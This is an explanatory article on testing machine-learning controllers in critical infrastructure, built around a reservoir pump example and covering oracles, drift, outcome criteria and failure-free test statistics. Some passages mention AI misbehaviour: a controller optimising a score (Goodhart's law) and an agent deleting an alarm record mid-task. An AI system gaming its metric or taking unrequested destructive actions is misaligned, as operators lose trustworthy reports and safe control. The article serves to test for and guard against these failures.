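# Testing AI systems whose decision logic changes, in critical infrastructure

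## Why a changing system cannot be tested against a list of expected answers

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that supply power, water, transport and other essential services. For decades, computers have controlled much of it using rules that engineers wrote line by line. A machine learning program instead derives its rule from data, often as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Some of these programs also change after they enter service, because their owners retrain them, a supplier replaces them with newer ones, or they keep learning while they run. This makes them awkward to test, because ordinary software testing requires someone to know the right answers beforehand.

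The equipment around such programs is called operational technology (OT). It consists of the computers, sensors and actuators (motors, valves, switches) that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers commonly divide it into levels using the Purdue model, with sensors and pumps at level 0 and a company's office networks at levels 4 and 5. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they flag odd sensor readings or estimate when a machine will need repair. Large language models, which generate text, typically run in the business systems at levels 4 and 5. The table behind this mixes established uses with potential ones and counts neither, so it shows where AI is or could be used but not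 how widely. A learned program that switches pumps by itself would be closer to the physical process than most of the table's examples.

### Specification, input, expected output

Acceptance testing is the check an owner makes before putting a system into use. Suppose a water utility buys a conventional pump controller. It is specified to start the pump when the water level falls below 2.0 metres, stop it when the level rises above 4.5 metres, and otherwise leave it as it is. A tester who has never seen the code can write test cases from this specification. If the level is 1.9 metres and the pump is off, the controller should start the pump. If the level is 4.6 metres and the pump is running, the controller should stop it. If the level is 3.0 metres and the pump is running, the controller should leave it running. The tester feeds in each input, compares the output with the expected one, and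 records a pass or a fail. An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed before testing, that the results must meet for the system to go into use or stay there. Here, the utility might require every case to pass.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct or acceptable. For the conventional controller, it is the column of expected outputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle more broadly, as a function that takes a whole sequence of stimuli and observations and returns true or false. A stimulus can be anything that affects the system, such as an input, a setting or a sensor reading, and an observation can be anything a tester can measure, including the power the machine draws. The function may be partial, meaning it returns no result for some sequences.

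If the three-line specification is replaced with a goal, such as "keep the level in range and spend little on electricity", and training on data produces the rule, the tester can still make up inputs, run the controller and log what it does, but can no longer fill in the column of expected outputs. Even fuzzing, which automatically generates and alters inputs in large numbers to find some that lead to unacceptable behaviour, does not supply those outputs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) explains that programmers build ordinary code deductively from requirements, whereas a learned system's logic comes inductively from training data, so nobody has specified the output before the model produces it. This is known as the test oracle problem, and ISO/IEC (2020), the joint international standards body, called it the main challenge of testing AI-based systems in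 its technical report.

The problem is older than machine learning. Barr and colleagues traced the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and collected 694 publications up to 2012 on oracles and related matters, 56 of which dealt with having no automatic oracle. People have long written programs to compute things they could not work out by other means. Established testing practice therefore partly carries over, and a later ISO/IEC specification (2025) applies the existing series of software testing standards to AI systems. Changing systems add a further problem. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the course text of an international body that certifies software testers, warns that when a system keeps learning after deployment, an initial set of expected results can quickly become invalid.

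Some learned models are easier to test than others. A forecast of tomorrow's water demand can be checked against tomorrow's meter readings, so the tester only has to decide how large an error to tolerate. A model that predicts equipment failure is harder to check, because if the crew replaces a part the model flagged, nobody finds out whether the part would have failed. A controller is harder still, because each decision it makes changes the situation for the next one.

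### A reservoir with two good schedules

A water utility might use a learned controller to run the two pumps that fill a town's reservoir. The controller reads the water level every minute, switches the pumps on or off, and must keep the level between 1.0 and 5.0 metres. Engineers retrain it every week on recent demand. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A version is the system as it stands between two changes to its model, data, settings or memory, so weekly retraining produces about 52 versions a year.

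The controller is invented, but it performs a real task. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with an optimising controller that recomputes its pumping plan at every step and allows for bounded errors in the demand forecast. On a model of the network of Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, it kept within its limits better than two simpler predictive controllers. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated control problems, includes a pump controller trained by trial and error in a hydraulic simulator. This controller was more resilient and more consistent than ordinary rules that switch pumps according to the current tank level. Both results come from simulated networks, so they show that the task is realistic for a computer to take on, but not how a real pumping station would fare.

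The arithmetic of a reservoir is short. In each hour the level rises by the inflow minus the demand, divided by the surface area. Let the surface be 1,000 square metres and let each pump deliver 200 cubic metres an hour. The town draws 100 cubic metres an hour until six in the morning and 200 for the rest of the day, and the level at midnight is 3.0 metres. Here are two ways of getting through the day:

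| Hours | Demand (m³/h) | Schedule A: pumps on | A: level at end (m) | Schedule B: pumps on | B: level at end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:00 | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 03:00–06:00 | 100 | 2 | 4.8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 06:00–15:00 | 200 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 15:00–24:00 | 200 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

Both schedules deliver 4,200 cubic metres, return the reservoir to 3.0 metres at midnight, and keep it well above the lower limit. Yet they differ from midnight until three in the afternoon, which covers 900 of the day's 1,440 decisions. Schedule A runs 12 of its 21 pump-hours before six in the morning, which saves money if electricity is cheaper at night. If both pumps failed at six, the reservoir would also take 19 hours to fall to the lower limit under A, compared with 10 hours under B. Schedule B never lets the reservoir rise above 3.3 metres, well clear of the upper limit, whereas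 A comes within 20 centimetres of it. A utility may well prefer one schedule, but it has no grounds for calling the other a malfunction.

If the tester had written down schedule B as the expected answers, a controller that followed schedule A would have failed 900 times on a day when nothing went wrong. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the tester writes down schedule A and night demand drops to 50 cubic metres an hour, a controller that follows the list lets the water rise above 5.0 metres at about 05:43, with every decision marked correct. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything that is right, and sound if everything it accepts is right. A list of pump decisions by the clock is neither. The tester could try to repair the list by giving the permitted decisions for every level, hour and rate of demand, but it would then be a description of the water levels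 the utility will accept, converted into pump settings, rather than a list of expected answers.

Testers could also use last week's version as the oracle, and Barr and colleagues list previous versions among the sources from which one can be derived. This works well for ordinary software, because an update that was meant to leave a function alone should not change its outputs. Retraining, however, is meant to change the outputs. If last week's version followed B and this week's follows A, testers who compare them will find 900 differences but no regression faults, which are failures on cases that the previous version handled acceptably. The differences may be worth examining, but testers still need another way to judge them.

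### Five kinds of change

People say that the behaviour of many kinds of AI systems "changes", and they mean at least five things. A tester needs to know whether the system in use is still the one that passed the test.

A frozen model can still give different outputs for the same input. Engineers usually build this randomness into language models deliberately, as CISA notes. Even without it, large networks can vary a little from run to run because of rounding and parallel hardware, according to ISTQB. A test on such a model can therefore pass and then fail with no change to the system, which is why *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness here as "distributional rather than point-valued". Testers can deal with this by repeating each test and counting the results. Those counts stay valid as long as the model stays frozen and the conditions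 of use stay the same. Marijan and Gotlieb confuse randomness with change over time when they attribute such change to non-determinism. Randomness does not alter a frozen model's odds of producing each output, whereas a controller that learns can change over time even if it is fully deterministic at every moment.

When engineers retrain a model and release it in versions, each test result applies directly only to the version tested. ISTQB calls a model that does not change after deployment "locked", and treats an updated locked system as typically a new system that needs a fresh round of testing. The reservoir controller is a locked system. Retesting every version becomes harder as releases become more frequent. If a new version is released every week, any test that takes longer than a week finishes after the version it tested has been replaced. Evidence from the previous version then applies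 to the new one only to the extent that someone can argue the two are alike in the relevant way.

A model that learns in operation has no releases. The tester examines its starting state, but according to ISTQB its behaviour then moves progressively away from what the test covered, and the test itself may change the system. If the reservoir controller updated itself after every reading, a one-hour test would span sixty versions. The tester can freeze a copy of the controller, but the results then apply to that copy while the original keeps changing. ISTQB suggests testing the learning mechanism itself under simulated changes, and rerunning an automated set of tests on the core functions whenever the system changes significantly. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, argues that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover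 every decision context of an autonomous system, especially if the system may modify its own logic after deployment. This argument rests on the number of possible situations rather than on an experiment, but it is hard to see how adding test cases would answer it. The difficulty of anticipating situations is also what makes such systems attractive. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-adaptation as a response to changes that are hard or impossible to deal with before the system runs, and a tester who has to write cases in advance faces the same unknowns as the designer did.

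How a system was trained does not determine which of these kinds it is. ISTQB's example of an adaptive system is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. But engineers can train a pump controller this way in a simulator and then freeze it, after which it is as fixed for the tester as any other program.

An operator that uses a supplier's hosted model may be unable to tell when the model has changed. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the operator sends it requests over a network. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the address, software and test records all look the same to the operator, but the records describe a model that is no longer in use. ISTQB places language models of this sort, which are locked while they run but updated periodically, between locked and adaptive systems. An operator could send the same questions every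 morning and watch for different answers, but where the outputs are random, a different answer proves little by itself. It helps more if the supplier reports which model is running. One of ISTQB's sample acceptance criteria requires the system to return the unique version identifier of the prediction model currently deployed. With this identifier, an operator can at least notice that its tests are out of date, provided that the supplier changes the identifier whenever it changes the model.

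An agent can change even when the model inside it stays the same. An agent is a program, now often built around a language model, that plans steps, uses software tools and acts on the results. Its behaviour also depends on the text it receives with each task, including its standing instructions and notes saved from earlier tasks. Suppose a maintenance-planning agent in the utility's office has saved a note that pump 2 vibrates and should be rested. If the crew repairs the pump and nobody deletes the note, the agent keeps planning around a fault that no longer exists. The definition of a version given above includes memory, so every saved note creates a new, untested version of the system, even if the model is the one the tester examined. Huo and colleagues report that no comprehensive framework yet exists for managing variation across an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and surroundings,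 and they list the reliability of self-evolving agents among the open problems.

A single system can combine several of these. For example, a hosted agent in normal operation can have random outputs, a growing memory and a supplier that updates the model.

### Drift: the world changes and the model does not

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. It can make the model perform worse even when the model is identical to the one that was tested, because the test conditions are out of date. CISA cites new data that the training data did not represent and changes to the production process as causes.

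The reservoir illustrates both halves of the definition. If a dairy opens in the town and draws water all night, the inputs change, because the controller has to handle a level of night demand that was rare or absent in its training. If instead the pumps wear until each delivers 160 cubic metres an hour instead of 200, demand may stay the same, but the relation between switching on a pump and the rise of the water changes. If the controller kept to schedule B with these worn pumps, the reservoir would lose 84 centimetres a day and fall below 1.0 metre late in the morning of the third day. A controller that reads the level every minute can react, but whether this one would react well depends on whether its training included anything like a weak pump. A test in which both pumps delivered their full 200 cubic metres an hour could not have shown whether it would.

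Retraining is the usual answer to drift, but it brings back the earlier problem because each retrained version has to be tested. It also corrects only for drift that shows up in the data. The utility retrains on recent demand, so the dairy's demand will be in the training set within a week or two. But if the demand record comes from meters in the town, it won't show that the pumps are worn, and each new version will start with the same wrong estimate of what a pump delivers.

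## Acceptance criteria that judge outcomes

Testers can specify the required outcome even when they cannot list the right pump decisions. An outcome-based acceptance criterion defines what must happen in the controlled process, regardless of which decisions the system makes. For example, the water level must stay between 1.0 and 5.0 metres. Schedules A and B both meet this criterion on an ordinary day, but schedule A violates it when night demand drops by half. The criterion still applies after retraining because it refers only to the water, so the utility can use it to test all 52 versions produced in a year.

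### Limits and deadlines

The level range is a hard limit, so a run fails if the water is outside it for even one minute. Checking this takes a log of the water level and two comparisons a minute. The utility could set similar limits on the pressure at the highest tap in town or on the day's electricity bill. But a hard limit gives only a pass or a fail, so a day when the water sinks to 1.01 metres gets the same result as a day when it stays at 3.0. Most engineers would want to know that the level had dropped so low.

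Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time. The tester writes comparisons with a threshold, such as "level at least 1.0", joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and specifies timing with "always", "at some point" and "until", each over a stated interval. Every requirement written this way has a robustness score, which shows whether the requirement is met and by what margin. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the rules for scoring comparisons and combinations of them. The rules for timing follow from these, since "always" amounts to an "and" over every moment and "at some point" to an "or".

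| Requirement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| level at least *c* | level minus *c* |
| level at most *c* | *c* minus level |
| not P | the score of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two scores |
| P or Q | the larger of the two scores |
| always P, over an interval | the smallest score of P in the interval |
| P at some point in an interval | the largest score of P in the interval |

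For "level always between 1.0 and 5.0 metres", these rules give the smallest distance to either limit. A day that ranges from 1.3 to 4.6 metres comes within 0.3 metres of the lower limit and 0.4 of the upper, so it scores 0.3 metres. Schedule A peaks at 4.8 metres and scores 0.2. Schedule B stays between 3.0 and 3.3 and scores 1.7. On the night of low demand, schedule A raises the water to 5.1 metres by six o'clock and scores minus 0.1. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive score always means the run met the requirement and a negative score always means the run broke it. A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether the run met the requirement.

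The score records only the worst moment, so a dip to 1.3 metres counts the same whether it lasts a minute or ten hours. The 2019 work develops an alternative that averages over time. If the tester adds a pressure requirement with "and", the score is the smaller of a number of metres and a number of bar. That comparison means little until someone has decided how many centimetres of water should count the same as a tenth of a bar.

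STL can also express recovery. The requirement "if the level is below 2.0 metres, it is back above within 30 minutes" becomes "always, either the level is at least 2.0 metres now or it is at some point in the next 30 minutes". In the afternoon the town draws 200 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls 20 centimetres an hour with both pumps off and rises 20 with both on. If the level falls below 2.0 metres with the pumps off, the controller therefore has 15 minutes to start both. If it takes ten, the level is back at 2.0 metres after 20 minutes. The score in metres is then less than two centimetres, which looks like a narrow pass, although the controller met its deadline with ten minutes to spare. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a second score, time robustness, which measures how far a trajectory could shift in time before the verdict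 changed. Its unit is time, which is more natural for deadlines than metres.

### Failure rates and baselines

Over thousands of simulated days, or decades of service, some runs will break a requirement, and the utility has to decide how often it can accept that, based on the damage. A dip below 2.0 metres reduces the reserve for firefighting, an overflow floods the road, and an empty reservoir leaves the town without water. Civil aviation sorts failures in this way into five severity classes, described in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). Failures in the worst class, "catastrophic", must occur less than once in a billion hours.

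A separate ceiling for each class of outcome prevents a new version from making up for more disasters with fewer minor failures. A single weighted score would allow that trade. Suppose a dip counts 1 point and an empty reservoir 1,000. The present version causes 20 dips a year and would empty the reservoir once in 1,000 years, which makes 21 points a year. A new version causes 5 dips a year and would empty the reservoir once in 100 years, which makes 15. The new version scores better, although it would empty the reservoir ten times as often. A heavy enough weight on the empty reservoir would reverse the result, but somebody has to choose that weight, and small errors in estimating the rare rate would then affect the score more than anything else. Putze and colleagues note that acceptance criteria for cars can also differ by severity level.

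A failure rate also depends on which situations the tester chose. If the tester runs 100 ordinary days and 100 days with a failed pump, and the controller fails on ten of the failed-pump days, the raw rate is 5 per cent. But if a pump fails on one day in a hundred, the utility should expect the controller to fail on about one day in a thousand. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an IDA guide for military testers, allows tests to over-represent rare events as long as analysts then weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use, known as the operating profile. Where nobody knows these frequencies, the guide suggests calculating the result for a range of possible values.

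Instead of an absolute rate, the utility can require the new version to do about as well as something it already trusts, such as the present controller or a good human operator. Medical researchers define "about as well" with a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration they are willing to accept, which they fix before the trial. Suppose long records show dips on 2 per cent of days under the present controller, and the utility will tolerate half a percentage point more in return for cheaper pumping. A new version passes if the data rule out a rate above 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A version that dips on 21 of 1,000 simulated days doesn't pass, because its observed rate is 2.1 per cent but its true rate could be as high as about 3. The same observed rate over 10,000 days would pass, because the upper bound falls to about 2.4 per cent.

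A test's starting assumption matters more here than the arithmetic. If the assumption is that there is no difference, a short test will pass almost any system, because a few days of data rarely show a difference. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the hypothesis that the system is worse than acceptable, which the data must reject before the system can pass. This limits the chance that a bad system passes by luck.

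If the utility retrains the controller weekly and compares each version only with the one before, every version may be half a percentage point worse than its predecessor and still pass. After a year, a controller that began with dips on 2 per cent of days could have them on 28 per cent. The utility should therefore at least add a comparison with a fixed reference. Matching a baseline is also not enough where the baseline itself performs badly, as the present controller may in heatwaves.

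### Comparing a hard day with an easier one

Testers can sometimes catch a fault without a threshold by comparing two runs. A metamorphic relation specifies how the results for two related inputs should compare. For example, if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, it should still refuse when the applicant's income drops and nothing else changes. The tester can check this without knowing whether the applicant deserves the loan.

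For controllers, such relations are hard to find without already knowing the right decisions. Some earlier work on self-driving cars used driving rules, such as slowing by 25 per cent in rain, which puts an expected answer back into the test. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, compares outcomes instead. One situation "relaxes" another if it is at least as easy, meaning that any policy that copes with the other could be adapted to cope with it. If the policy under test copes with the harder situation but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. Enişer counts a failure as a bug only if a better policy would have failed less often.

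In the reservoir example, suppose pump 2 is out of service from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on one simulated day, and only until 10 a.m. on another that is otherwise identical. Any schedule that works on the first day also works on the second, because the controller can leave pump 2 off until 6 p.m. If the controller gets through the long outage but lets the reservoir overflow when the pump comes back early, the tester has found a fault without having to judge how the pumps should be run. Testing with lower demand is less straightforward. Schedule A overflows the reservoir when the town draws less water at night, so the tester can't reuse the harder day's schedule and has to argue that some other schedule would work.

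Enişer tried the idea on three simulated games: driving a car through traffic, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. Where a policy failed from some state, one version of the test tried up to 500 slightly harder variants of that state and reported a bug if the policy succeeded from any of them. The changes had to be small, because a policy that fails in one situation seldom succeeds in a much harder one. The tests found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies. This is good evidence that the method works where obstacles are easy to remove or shrink, but there are more ways in a water network than in a game for a supposedly easier day to turn out harder. The method also reports no bug when a controller fails on both the easier and the harder day, so it can supplement a limit on the water level but not replace it.

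### Where the thresholds come from

Someone still has to justify criteria such as "1.0 metre" or "once in a hundred years". The most detailed method for doing this comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function's specification or performance is inadequate. It applies only to road vehicles, so a water utility can use its reasoning but cannot claim to comply with it.

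Putze and colleagues quote the standard as defining an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" and a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". For example, an acceptance criterion might state how many collisions per kilometre are tolerable. The validation target could then be the number of kilometres that test cars must drive without an incident, as evidence that the criterion is met.

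Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. Braking for no reason is hazardous because it can cause a rear-end collision. In the example, the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions over the same distance driven. Dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of these collisions, both taken from national statistics, gives the average distance between collisions. To make the requirement stricter, the manufacturer should use a high estimate of distance and a low estimate of collisions, and may add a further safety factor. Only after setting the requirement does the manufacturer choose a test method and calculate how much driving would show that the system meets it.

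Suppose 40 similar reservoirs under human control overflowed 20 times in 25 years. That is one overflow per 50 reservoir-years, and a safety factor of two makes the criterion one in 100 years. The utility could also start from the harm. If it accepts a flooded house once in 2,000 years, and one overflow in 20 reaches a house, it can again accept one overflow in 100 years. The standard contains a calculation that starts from harm, but Putze and colleagues find it too simple. It leaves out other hazardous behaviours that might lead to the same harm, and it treats the conditional probabilities as known facts about the world when they can depend on the system. The second problem matters especially when a system changes. If retraining moves the controller from schedule B to schedule A, the water is now highest before six in the morning, when nobody is around to notice an overflow. Perhaps one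 in five would then reach a house, and the acceptable rate of overflows would drop to one in 400 years, even though the criterion for harm is unchanged.

They also object more broadly that the core clauses do not require anyone to quantify risk, and that "harm" covers injury to people but not damage to property. A utility that applied this definition literally could leave a town without water for a day and record no harm if nobody fell ill.

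The standard permits several rationales for a threshold, including that the new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones, or that it should prevent more harm than it causes. Another is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which sets no fixed number but requires the owner to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. A float switch that cuts the pumps when the reservoir is nearly full is cheap, so the utility should fit one even if the controller already meets its overflow limit, but it probably need not build a second reservoir. The principle also applies to choosing between versions. If last week's version overflowed less often in simulation and costs no more to run, the utility needs a reason to install this week's, even when both are within the limit.

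In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes that the vehicles be as safe as such drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

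The draft does not test for the outcome directly. Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The UK government left it out because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, collision records vary in quality between police forces, and collisions are known only after the vehicles are on the road. The ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather, and ministers must assess the fleet's safety every year once it is in service. This is a serious objection to relying on outcomes alone, because the government had written an outcome into law but judged that it could not measure it at the moment of approval. Still, the principles do not prescribe exact responses. "Adapt to the weather" leaves the speed open, much as "keep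 a reserve before a hot day" would leave the pump schedule open. A utility can also simulate thousands of days and count the overflows before it switches a controller on, although the results are only as good as the simulator.

### Objections to judging by outcomes

A good outcome can be luck. Suppose the controller lets the level sink to 1.1 metres by noon on a hot day, but the day passes because a thunderstorm then cuts demand. Conversely, Porter and colleagues point out that the best decision available in the circumstances can still fail. They recommend continuous measures of progress along the way, which they compare to counting yards gained in American football rather than only games won. The robustness score partly does this, since 0.1 metres is a poor score even on a day that passed. A simulator allows a stronger check that is impossible in service, where the tester restarts from the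 state at noon and runs a thousand different afternoons. If the water runs low on 300 of them, the pass was luck.

A system that produces good outcomes in many tests may still produce bad ones in conditions that nobody tested. Porter and colleagues want testers to build and check a model of how the system decides, so that they can tell which changes in conditions matter. This would help, but a controller that changes every week might need a new model every week, whereas testers can rerun outcome tests automatically.

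Harm can also occur after the measuring window closes. With the worn pumps, schedule B ends its first day at 2.16 metres, a comfortable score of 1.16, so a one-day test would pass the controller even though the reservoir runs low two days later. A longer window would catch this, and so would a condition on the final state. For example, if the criterion also requires the day to end at 3.0 metres or more, the controller fails on the first evening. Slower harms are harder to test for. Frequent starts wear out motors over years, and water that stands too long in a full reservoir loses its disinfectant. The tester can only count pump starts and estimate the age of the water, and hope that these are good proxies for the harm.

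An AI agent may do damage that does not show in the result the tester inspects. Huo and colleagues argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool use and observations. For example, the utility's maintenance-planning agent could produce a sensible plan but delete an alarm record along the way. Testers could catch the deletion by defining the outcome to include every file and database the agent touched. They would still miss bad reasoning that led to a sound plan, for which the trajectory is better evidence.

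Averages hide rare disasters. A controller that scores 1.7 metres on 999 days and overflows by half a metre on the thousandth has an average score of almost exactly 1.7. Thresholds based on averages have the same weakness. *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) notes that existing methods base the criterion on average numbers of crashes or deaths, and questions whether such values reflect acceptable risk. Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, and a utility would have similar reason to look separately at the homes on the hill, which lose pressure first. Setting a ceiling for each severity class and reporting the worst day instead of the mean address only the disasters that occur during the test. To find rarer ones, the tester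 has to search for bad cases deliberately, and even a long search may miss one.

Acceptance criteria are also subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Porter and colleagues cite a history of AI systems that won competitions and then struggled with other tasks or measures. If engineers trained the controller on the robustness score for the level range, it would learn to hold the water at 3.0 metres, where the score reaches its maximum of 2.0. It would ignore the price of electricity and start the day with a smaller reserve than the lower-scoring schedule A. Adding criteria for cost and reserve helps, as does keeping some measures and scenarios out of training. But selection can do the same harm as training. If a utility tries several retrained versions each week on one fixed set of simulated days and installs whichever passes, it gradually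 fits its controller to those days. New scenarios reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they usually come from the same simulator.

Finally, any controller would fail in some scenarios. If a main bursts and loses 2,000 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 200, two pumps at full capacity cannot stop the water level from falling 1.8 metres an hour. Blaming the controller would be unfair and would make its real faults harder to find among failures that no retraining could fix. Enişer's definition of a bug avoids this problem in principle, and testers can apply it without knowing the best policy by using relations between harder and easier days. They can also filter out scenarios that no policy could solve.

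The filter needs care because whether a scenario is hopeless may depend on what the controller did earlier. Suppose the main bursts at six in the morning, and the reservoir loses 2.7 metres in the 90 minutes before a crew closes it. Under schedule A, the reservoir is at 4.8 metres when the main bursts and falls to 2.1 metres. Under schedule B, it is at 3.0 metres when the main bursts, and the town runs short whatever the controller does next. A tester who starts the simulation at the burst would discard schedule B's failure as unavoidable, but one who starts it at midnight would count the failure against the controller.

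## How much failure-free testing proves, before and after an update

Once the utility has fixed its criteria, it has to show that the controller meets them. The simplest evidence is a long run in which nothing goes wrong. A day is bad if the controller breaks any criterion, and clean otherwise. Suppose the utility requires fewer than one bad day in 1,000. It has seen none so far, and wants to know how many clean days in a row would be good evidence that the controller meets that limit.

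### One version that stays the same

If every day has the same probability *p* of being bad, independently of the other days, then *n* days in a row are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this is 0.05 or less, a controller with a failure rate of *p* or higher would produce such a run at most one time in 20, so a tester who observes one can exclude failure rates of *p* or higher at 95 per cent confidence. The run must last at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) days, which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

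| Failure rate to exclude | Clean days needed | Time on one reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 59 | 2 months |
| 1 day in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.2 years |
| 1 day in 100 years | 109,418 | 300 years |

The last row is the overflow criterion from the previous section. Forty similar reservoirs running the same version could together accumulate the required failure-free operating time in seven and a half years, if they did not all share the same weather.

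The 95 per cent means that a utility that always waited this long would approve at most one in 20 of the unacceptable controllers it tested. It does not mean that this particular controller has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable, because that also depends on how likely it was to be acceptable before the test. Other confidence levels still require hundreds or thousands of clean days. For a limit of one bad day in 1,000, 50 per cent confidence takes 693 clean days and 99 per cent takes 4,603. A single bad day during the test raises the requirement for 95 per cent confidence from 8.2 years to about 13.

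### What the rule takes for granted

Test days are not independent. A heatwave lasts a week or more, and a controller that copes with its first day will probably cope with its second. In the extreme case where each week passes or fails as a whole, 2,995 days amount to 428 separate trials, which rule out a failure rate of 0.7 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds without that assumption. Those bounds use the assessor's beliefs about the system as well as the test results, an approach explained below.

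The test days must also match the operating profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A controller that fails on 5 per cent of heatwave days, and on no other days, fails on one day in 2,000 when heatwaves make up 1 per cent of days. If their share rises to 4 per cent, it fails on one day in 500.

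Testers can partly protect themselves by making the test harder than reality. If heatwaves fill a fifth of the test days, and heatwave days are at least as likely to go wrong as ordinary ones, then a bound from the test also holds for an ordinary year. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) set out this reasoning in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They add that it can fail if the testers have misjudged which situations are hard, or if a fault in their test generator has changed the situations themselves.

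The rule also assumes that the test oracle detects every bad day. If it misses half of them, the test needs twice as many clean days.

### Rare failures are out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft computers whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running a single computer would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 computers the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is poor evidence about a rate.

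*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet ten times as large would need 15 months, but only if the software did not change during that time. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those.

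These figures apply to tests with no failures. To estimate a failure rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only rule out a higher one, testers need to observe about 96 failures, which takes longer the rarer failures are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate this precisely would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. For a reservoir with one bad day in 1,000, it would take 263 years.

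Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. To represent an assessor with no initial opinion, they used a prior under which a system that has run for time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. After 1,000 failure-free days, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. Unless the utility has other good reasons to trust the controller, it must observe 100 failure-free years before it has even odds of another 100.

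Testers can get around the shortage of test days by simulating operation faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could establish even the one-in-a-billion figure in 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second, but a reservoir is a slow system. If a simulator gets through a day in one second, 2,995 days take 50 minutes, and a week of computing without a failure would exclude anything worse than one bad day in 550 years. However, that limit applies to failures in the simulator, so its value for the real reservoir depends largely on the simulator's quality. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs on one real day in 500, and the controller always fails in that condition, the real failure rate is at least one day in 500 however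 long the computer runs.

*IEC 61508* is the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, most strongly for systems with the most demanding safety requirements, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What carries over after an update

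These calculations apply to a single version of the controller. If the utility replaces the controller every Monday and restarts the count, each version can accumulate at most seven days without a failure. Since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05, a failure-free week rules out only daily failure rates above roughly 35 per cent. A controller that failed on one day in four, on average, would still have a 13 per cent chance of getting through the week without a failure.

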